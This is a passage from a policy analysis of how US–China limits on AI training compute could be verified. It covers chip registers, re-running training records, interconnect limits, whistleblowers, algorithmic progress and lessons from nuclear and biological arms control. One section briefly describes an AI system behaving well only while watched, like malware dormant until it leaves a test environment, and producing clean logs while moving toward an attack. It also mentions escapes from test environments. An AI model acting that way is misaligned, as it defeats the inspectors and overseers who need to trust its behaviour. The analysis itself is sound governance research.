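|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | | | |
| Chip registers and site visits | Declared chips are where the state says | Under a year | Chips that nobody registered |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of the four claims | Very little | A small, loyal group |
| National intelligence | Any of the four claims | Already exists | Well-guarded projects |
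| **Proof** | | | |
| Re-running samples of work | A declared run happened as described | One to five years | Work that nobody declared |
| Sealed tests of models | A declared model passes an agreed test | Basic versions exist | Abilities the test doesn't bring out |
| **Infrastructure** | | | |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | The groups aren't training one large model together | Under a year | A run small enough for one group |
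| Power meters and other sensors | Known chips did no large amount of extra work | Under two years for simple versions | Anything within the margin of error |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips fits the declared work | Unsolved technical problems | Traffic that the taps can't see or read |
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | At least two years, then time to replace old chips | Flaws built into the chip |

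Some of the same people worked on these four reports, so their broad agreement that checks are possible should count for less than agreement among four independent reports. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford papers. Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft treaty, also wrote the MIRI overview with Lisa Thiergart and contributed to the Oxford report.

### Following the chips

A register would list every AI chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors would visit data centres to count chips and use cameras to check whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today. New chips would be fairly easy to include because inspectors could start tracking them at the factory. Counting existing chips would be much harder, since there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record.

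Inspectors could detect a large secret transfer of chips by checking a small random sample of those on the register. Suppose the register lists four million chips, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, by an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. If a state secretly moved 29,000 of them to another site, inspectors who asked to see about 410 chips, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. If it moved only 290, they would have to ask for about 41,000 to have the same chance. They would also have to decide whether a missing chip had been secretly moved, because some would have broken or got lost.

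Random checks can't find a chip that was never on the register. Barnett worries most about smuggled chips, which leave no formal sales records. States might also stockpile chips if they expected a ban, or refuse to let inspectors see the ones in military data centres. Even an honest state would therefore have trouble proving that it had no hidden chips.

Servers at known places could eventually check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which gives a rough limit on how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years to develop. But each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

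### Checking what the chips did

After inspectors locate the chips, they still have to find out how the chips are being used. Training a model and running a finished one both consist of basic arithmetic, so an inspector in the data centre would see no difference.

One way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer keeps a detailed record of the run, including its data, its settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors pick a few segments at random and run them again in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results roughly match, the record is probably accurate. This takes far less compute than the original run. However, a state might be able to construct a plausible record of training that never took place, and researchers are still developing tests to catch that.

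Re-running the declared work shows that it happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would therefore add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. Developers often repeat operations to save memory, which complicates the comparison. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run declared as 10²⁵ because of this repetition. If inspectors couldn't tell honest repetition from secret work, a state could hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the difference. That is a twentieth of a frontier run, but five times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

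Sensors could help show what a chip is doing, since its power use, for instance, depends partly on its task. But Scher and Thiergart note that a state could disguise training by running it perhaps 20% slower, which a government could easily tolerate. They suggest letting inspectors briefly read the code while measuring the chips doing approved work. Afterwards, the inspectors would check only the sensors, and ask to see the code again if the readings changed.

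A cruder method is to make training large models impractical. Training one takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while dozens or a few hundred chips can run a finished model efficiently. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for the data that training requires. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this within a year, using existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to read any code.

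This would work very well for enforcing a limit near today's frontier but poorly for the MIRI draft's lower ceiling. On the earlier assumptions, 128 chips working alone would take about 62 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to complete 10²⁴. The measure could also prevent legitimate uses that involve images or video, and it would stop working if researchers found ways to train over slow links.

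Network taps would copy a random sample of the traffic between chips, and inspectors could compare that sample with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think a small margin of error might require one tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. The strongest taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

Features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view. A chip could run only approved system software and sign a record of which code and data it had used. But the chip would be reporting on its own work, and one side might distrust the company that made it. Such features also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and they calculate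 that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

All of these methods handle material that governments and companies want to keep secret. Cryptographers have found ways to run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to someone who never sees the data, as an article in Lawfare explains. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a simpler arrangement for now, in which inspectors would examine random samples of the records in facilities with no outside connection. They would switch to cryptographic proofs if these became practical.

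Proof of this kind has some support in China. Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that a developer shouldn't be the only one to hold the records showing which model ran and what it did. Dong's position is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government would let American inspectors test the records.

### Relying on people

Using whistleblowers and interviews to check limits on AI requires almost no new technology. Training a frontier model takes many people, and large groups struggle to keep secrets. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres, who might also notice something odd.

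Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, so they would know if it was false. They would regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Interviews could also expose employees who had agreed to lie, because they would have to keep their stories consistent.

Relying on insiders to report violations could work unevenly between the United States and China, since an engineer in California who reports one risks much less than an engineer in Beijing. Dodge and Hochberg complain that American companies would have to obey a treaty while Chinese ones might not, and the same concern applies here. A well-run secret project would also employ only a few people and watch them closely, which is becoming easier as AI takes over more of the research. The least expensive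 check may therefore get weaker just as governments start to need it.

Company reports can't replace outside checks. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China have required developers to document their own systems, and that outsiders still have to check. States have the same incentive as companies to report favourably on themselves.

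### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install simple, specialised equipment in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides had examined and trusted. Harack and colleagues deliberately made their task hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

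Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement needed very soon, because they think inspectors with enough access could check compliance without mature technology. If there is no secure way to test a record of what the chips did, an inspector can read the code. In an emergency, governments could switch chips off and let each other confirm that the chips had no power. Whether limits could be checked therefore depends partly on how frightened governments are. Governments desperate for an agreement could start checking within a year, but they would have to wait for better tools if they wanted to protect their secrets and keep using their chips.

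Those tools have had few trials. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that tested a model for safety inside chips designed to keep both the model and the test confidential. Amodo is building a pilot of the re-running method with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

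Lucid's site is particularly valuable because the people attacking the system control the test plan. But Amodo, which is seeking support for the field, describes both projects without reporting results from either. A rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, while the worked example has 29,000. None of the three trials tested the methods between rival governments.

Funding has also been short. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They identified $4.1 million in grants for research on tamper-resistant monitoring hardware in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware security mechanisms more generally. Even the larger total is about a hundredth of a percent of the cost of replacing those four million chips.

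According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), governments could set up a partial verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. More than a year after the RAND and Oxford reports, Shih and colleagues still say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

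### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Even if the tools worked and two governments agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit could become ineffective within a few years. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, the rate cited in the MIRI draft, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model four years later with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 360 chips for 100 days. Developers could then build the kind of system the ban was meant to prevent while staying under the limit.

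The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, but for the efficiency of running models rather than training them. It bases this estimate on the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

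Some newer estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, from estimates that range from twofold to 400-fold, but calls its method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has yet needed to reach each level of ability, and finds that this amount halves every two months.

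The next table shows how long it would take for the compute needed to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, which would reduce the number of chips needed from 29,000 to 290.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed each year | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end of its recent range | 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | About 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI's recent best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
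| Epoch AI, high end of its recent range | 50-fold | 1.2 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

This range would be almost useless to negotiators who had to write a number into a treaty. A ceiling might last through several rounds of talks or be outdated before both countries had ratified it. The uncertainty comes mainly from poor data, since companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and developers can tune a model to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure ability.

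A ceiling might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, developers kept below a ceiling would gain less from new algorithms than the historical figures suggest.

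That would greatly help arms control, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for runs a hundred thousand times larger are extrapolated. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress came from better training data. For example, developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Existing large models therefore make it easier to build capable small ones below the ceiling.

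Reproducing older AI capabilities takes fewer resources over time, but the largest training runs are becoming easier to detect. The compute they use has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, one more year of growth would turn the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example into one that needed about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts. Inspectors would find it easier to monitor whoever was in the lead than to stop everyone else from eventually catching up.

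For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could indefinitely prevent anyone from developing a particular ability. They think it could let governments examine the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread. This is a good argument for Wagman's pact, which would govern when developers slow down, but a weaker one for a ban that might have to last for decades. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this problem by restricting research as well.

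### What would remain hard to check

The RAND scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A project using 3,000 chips for 90 days would perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the MIRI draft's ceiling. Checking smaller projects would mean watching many more sites and measuring them more precisely. The draft's rules on small clusters might work, but only with far more intrusion than the RAND scheme involves.

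A state could also spread a large training run over many small sites that each looked harmless. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet companies to look for unusual traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. A competent state might avoid detection by the internet companies, and lowering the limit on cluster size would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

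Finished models are even harder to control. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single small cluster can run it. A leading open model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett argues that if a state trained a dangerous model and then regretted it, the state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy. He concludes that governments have to stop anyone from training such a model, which requires them to know in advance that it would be dangerous.

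Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to improve only from very limited today to limited after five years of work. These weapons are hard to check because they move around, may need little compute, and run software that no army wants a rival to examine.

Many of the limits scientists have proposed concern what a model can do, which counting chips doesn't reveal. If a state let inspectors test a model, the inspectors could in theory confirm, without copying it, that it was the same one the state was using. Scher and Thiergart consider that part nearly solved for basic tests, although today's chips may not be secure enough. They are much less satisfied with the tests themselves, because researchers don't always know what to look for or how to bring out everything a model can do.

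So Wagman's warning signs and the IDAIS red lines would be harder to verify than a ceiling in FLOP, even though they are closer to what people fear. A ceiling is easier to check mainly because checking it doesn't require judging whether a given model is dangerous.

The compute approach answers Kissinger and Allison's objection for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but not for ideas. A researcher who finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute weakens every ceiling in force, and may need only a whiteboard and some small experiments to do it. Governments could restrict the experiments that use the most compute, and could interview researchers as the MIRI draft proposes. But some researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate. If AI systems took over the research, inspectors would have nobody to interview and would have to work out from the chips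 which models running on them were designing new ones.

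## Where the comparison with nuclear arms control holds and where it fails

Inspectors who study a country's chips closely enough to find a hidden training run will also learn how that country builds AI. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem with missile factories and occasionally solved it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear experience for guidance on AI. How far the nuclear lessons apply to AI depends on why rival states sometimes manage to limit their weapons.

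### How much checking a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their arms. States spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their militaries in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to build weapons. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state can always let the other side inspect.

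The trouble is that the visitors see more than they came for. In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round A either offers B a share of whatever they are quarrelling over or takes some costly action, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to spend k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If B tries to arm, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B has admitted monitors. (Similar results hold if both sides can arm.)

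A deal deters B from cheating secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is what A and B together save by avoiding conflict and arming, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished B. δ is a discount factor slightly less than 1. The left side is what B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that B's attempt to get the weapon comes to light, because A detects it or because it succeeds and everyone sees the result. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

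With invented values of 10 for S and 1 for k, and ignoring the discount, the detection that A needs looks like this:

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance of success each round (λ) | Detection needed each round (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% |
| 60 | 10% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 89% |

A technology needs much closer monitoring if cheating brings a larger or faster advantage. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few secret weapons matter more when there are supposed to be none. By the same logic, a limit on AI that both countries already have would be easier to police than a ban on superintelligence, because one hidden success in building superintelligence might be decisive.

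Monitoring also has an upper limit, because the more B reveals, the better A would do in a war or an arms race against it. Beyond some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, so B won't open up that far. A deal is therefore possible only if the least transparency that deters cheating is no more than B can safely allow. If inspections in the example became too revealing once detection passed 50%, the two sides could make a deal in the first three rows but not in the fourth.

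Sometimes one state can see enough of its rival's activity from outside that the two can agree without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed no military secrets, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. They blame the trade-off between transparency and security for much of what others attribute to mistrust.

### Three arms races

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

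Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how weak it was. The head of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

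In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. They dropped this demand after working out what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. In the second round of talks, they asked for close inspection of just one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

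The three cases illustrate the trade-off well. Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how often the trade-off decided the outcome. They also argue that improvements in satellites explain why the superpowers failed to freeze their missiles in 1964 but succeeded in limiting them in 1972. Vaynman has since given a different explanation.

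### Look-alikes and technologies that are everywhere

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute much of that change to the rockets themselves. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. By the end of the decade it was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell the missiles from the space rockets, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

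Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, given what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Outsiders need more access when they can't distinguish the uses, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies and found a "dead zone" of technologies with both problems.

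| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Ceilings, checked by satellite and later by inspectors too |
| Production of material for nuclear bombs | No | Narrowly | The NPT, with IAEA inspections |
| Large warships between the wars | Yes | Widely | Ceilings without inspectors |
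| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Widely | A ban without verification |
| AI, as Vaynman and Volpe expect it to develop | No | Widely | No binding limits |

The ratings cover the production of bomb material rather than nuclear warheads. A warhead has no civilian equivalent and only one use, so it would presumably score well on both scales. But it is also small and easy to hide, which is a separate problem.

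Space weapons became harder to control by treaty as space technology spread. In 1967, when satellites were few and did simple jobs, the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit and rely on their own intelligence to check compliance. Between 1978 and 1989 they tried three times to ban weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. AI is now spreading through armies and economies, so this history is a reason for states to negotiate early.

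Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", but they didn't test AI among their technologies, and they excluded components such as microprocessors. Their forecast also concerns agreements that restrict military AI while allowing civilian AI. Inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two apart if an agreement limited all large training runs, civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to control by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody wanted to lose the use of lorries, and few governments will want to give up the economic benefits of larger AI models.

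Some experts would instead try to separate military from civilian uses of AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls traditional arms control ill-suited to AI that matches humans in all areas, and proposes an "AI cartel" to distinguish the two uses. If this worked, it would move AI out of the dead zone. But an army and a bank can use the same model, and the cartel's members would have to show that their armies weren't using civilian models.

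AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that states only partly follow the pattern of accepting stricter checks on more dangerous weapons. It suggests that light measures, such as reporting and monitoring requirements, would be easier to transfer to AI than intrusive inspections. Even if scientists persuade governments that AI is dangerous, those governments may therefore not accept strict verification.

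### A duty to declare

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, examines an agreement much less restrictive than a ban. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance, and prohibit any that were undeclared or unmonitored. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip registers and ask for access if they didn't match. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

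Daley takes three warnings from the history of arms control:

1. **Proof of compliance and secrets come together.** To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, and which sites do national-security work.
2. **Better monitoring can mean better spying.** AI can draw conclusions from harmless-looking records. Patterns of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite photographs and data on hiring, they might reveal when its next model is due. A government also has to consider what its rival's future AI could extract from records handed over today.
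3. **Politicians decide how much checking is enough.** The test-ban dispute over three or seven inspections was one example. Another concerned the possibility of muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that made it easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be.

He argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Sceptics in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better AI makes monitors both more capable and more intrusive, so better monitoring can make a deal less likely.

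The INF talks suggest that negotiators can get out of this loop. The Americans settled for less access, engineers supplied a sensor that inspectors could use to answer one question, and Soviet leaders decided that their secrets mattered less than their generals claimed. Daley wants something comparable for AI, which he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected. He cites research that reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but accepts that nobody knows whether the idea would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Some cryptographic and hardware methods now in development have the same aim.

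He also recommends that scientists test the tools together before governments harden their positions. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also wants the work to start now and warns against planning verification around the worst case.

Some opponents of arms control have the opposite worry, that Washington won't act on violations. According to NIPP (2026), the think tank where Michaela Dodge works, it is reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, some of the people who demand stricter checks are trying to compensate for weak enforcement rather than to wreck the agreement. Better sensors wouldn't satisfy them, because they would want to know in advance how the president would respond to a detected violation.

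### Mutual vulnerability and a lasting lead

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. This made the gain from cheating on an arms limit, which Coe and Vaynman call G, fairly small, because a hundred hidden warheads wouldn't have saved either country from retaliation.

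If the first country to build a much more capable AI system gained a permanent advantage, even a small violation of an agreement could decide the race. Daley says that arms-control scholarship still offers useful methods in such a race, but that the race may offer no basis for restraint comparable to the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. Nobody knows whether the advantage would be permanent, but a government may be unwilling to risk letting its rival go first.

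According to War on the Rocks, however, Washington has repeatedly pushed for treaties that would lock in American advantages rather than equality. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each side fly over the other's territory, promised the Americans a large gain in intelligence, while Soviet security depended on hiding weakness. An American president might therefore like an AI agreement that preserved an American lead. China would have little reason to accept it, just as the Soviet Union had little reason to accept Open Skies, which it rejected.

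AI could still make China and the United States vulnerable at once, as Katzke and Futerman argue, if neither can control what it builds. But that danger is much harder to demonstrate than the danger of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders could see American missile tests and count submarines, whereas Chinese and American leaders have to rely largely on scientists who disagree about how great the danger of losing control is.

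Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated about them. According to Minval Politika's summary, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* argues that no comparable event has turned fear of AI into political action, and that this year's escapes from test environments are too remote from most people's lives to do so. Expert agreement would therefore have to create some of the political pressure that Hiroshima created for nuclear arms control, which would be hard to do with surveys and open letters.

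### Governments and companies

Kissinger and Allison put private ownership first on their list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons. It complicates a treaty because two governments would sign, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would have to do much of the work. Daley notes that these companies each have their own secrets and incentives.

Private ownership can also help arms control, though the nuclear comparison tends to hide this. Coe and Vaynman argue that a civilian firm's site is safer to open to inspectors than a military base, because fewer state secrets are kept near what is being inspected. They say this is why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran closely covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Perry World House argued in 2026 that the obstacles from private involvement and rapid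 change are often overstated. Companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

Companies will still want to protect their trade secrets, but that need not rule out inspections. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany joined the NPT anyway, partly to show Moscow through inspections that it wasn't building a bomb. Chemical companies later pressed negotiators to limit inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but its inspectors still visit commercial plants.

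Chemical weapons are perhaps the best precedent for AI in this respect, because the civilian industry is huge and outsiders can't easily tell a peaceful plant from a dangerous one. But Vaynman and Volpe observe that only a few specialised military units handled the weapons, so an inspector at a chemical plant learned little about the rest of the army. An inspector at an AI data centre could learn more about a country's military every year, as armies put AI into intelligence, planning and weapons.

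### Decades and months

The delay between a violation and its consequences made many older agreements workable. Suppose intelligence services have a 5% chance each week of noticing a secret project. They would almost certainly discover a battleship that took three years to build, but would have only about an even chance of discovering a training run that took 100 days.

Even successful detection might come too late. A navy can respond while a rival's battleship is still half-built, but somebody can copy an AI model as soon as training ends. Daley says that a system that detects a training run only after it ends "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence from chips during training, quick procedures for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties agreed in advance.

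Researchers at Perry World House partly answer the concern about speed by arguing that armies adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it. They say an agreement signed now would therefore cover military systems that change over years rather than months. This argument is persuasive for AI in nuclear command, their project's main concern, because generals have to change training and doctrine before a new system matters. It applies less to dangerous models that don't need an army to adopt them.

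### A weapon that might act by itself

Unlike a warhead, an AI system could break an agreement that its government meant to keep, and could behave well only while being watched. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares such behaviour to malware that stays inactive until it has left a test environment. A military model might produce correct authentication logs while its reasoning moved towards an attack. Inspectors would have to assess the system as well as the state, and existing treaties give them no method for that.

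Reciprocity would also become riskier, because an AI that attacked without orders could end a restraint that both sides wanted to keep, much as stray German bombers did in 1940.

But the same feature could make a treaty easier to reach. In Coe and Vaynman's model, successful arming always benefits the state that does it. They set aside the case where a state doesn't want to arm, because it wouldn't need a deal. A leader who came to believe that a certain kind of AI would escape everyone's control would be closer to that case, because they would expect to gain less from building it. In the earlier table, if cheating has a 10% chance of success each round, cutting the gain from 100 to 60 reduces the detection needed from 89% to 44%. That is below the 50% that inspections could safely provide, so a deal becomes possible without better technology.

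Of the factors in this comparison, scientists can most influence how much a state expects to gain from a secret AI project. Agreement among them can make such a project look less worthwhile, and weaker inspections may then be enough, although data centres would be no easier to inspect. This works only on leaders who fear losing control of their own systems. A leader who thinks his engineers could control what others couldn't will value a secret project as highly as before.

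### What the Biological Weapons Convention suggests

Biological weapons may be a better comparison than nuclear weapons for much of AI. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and an inspector would see commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Governments later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the talks failed. Daley blames both the technology and ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

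Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its verification problems left it flawed. That is slightly generous to the theory, since most of the world has joined a treaty in what they consider a dead zone for arms control. Still, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme is what Coe and Vaynman would predict when cheating is unlikely to be detected.

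The United States could accept that risk because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had a nuclear arsenal to deter a Soviet attack of any kind. The Soviet Union cheated, but the United States did not lose the Cold War as a result. If AI gave a cheater a decisive lead, however, a treaty of this sort would leave the honest party defenceless.

Daley places large training runs between biology and missiles. The runs need big industrial sites, much as making bomb material needs reactors or enrichment plants, while finished models are closer to microbes. So the nuclear comparison works better before a model is trained than after.

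For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by restricting the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, because their use is hard to hide. With AI, states might promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Vaynman and Volpe admit that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. A delayed response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be useless after an irreversible loss of control.

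### The treaties themselves

Anyone who cites nuclear arms control as a model also has to explain its recent setbacks. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, writes that this removed the last binding transparency arrangement for American and Russian strategic weapons. The NPT review conference ended in May without agreement, even though its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

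Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending New START. The treaty did not end because missiles had become harder to count. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* argues that political will matters more than whether an object is physical. Even at its best, US-Russian verification covered only selected weapons and took decades to negotiate. The article concludes that states could also test the riskiest AI models if they wanted to. It is right that countable weapons didn't save the treaty, but willing governments would still need something to check, and AI offers much less to check than missiles do.

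States' willingness to pursue arms control can also return unexpectedly. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries. Gorbachev's rise to power fits that argument well.

The Cold War record is also a limited guide to AI because it almost entirely concerns the United States and the Soviet Union. China has never accepted a ceiling on its nuclear arsenal, and Vaynman and Volpe describe it as unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. Its negotiators would enter AI talks without the decades of mutual inspection that American and Russian officials had, and they would be starting with a technology that is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons.

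## What the United States and China have agreed since 2023

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2023, although China has never let American inspectors count its missiles. The talks have led to several statements, a dialogue and a plan for a channel to report incidents. None of these limits how capable an AI system either country may build, or gives either country a right to check on the other.

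| Date | What the two governments committed to | Form | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Study potentially catastrophic risks from frontier AI together | Declaration with 26 other countries and the EU | None |
| 15 November 2023 | Start government talks on AI | Announcement at a summit | None |
| 14 May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate accounts of one meeting | None |
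| 16 November 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching lines in each side's account of a summit | None |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Launch a government dialogue on AI | Announcements after a summit | None |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Hold the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents | Parallel lists of summit results | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Spoken understanding that American officials have described | None |

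### From Bletchley to Lima

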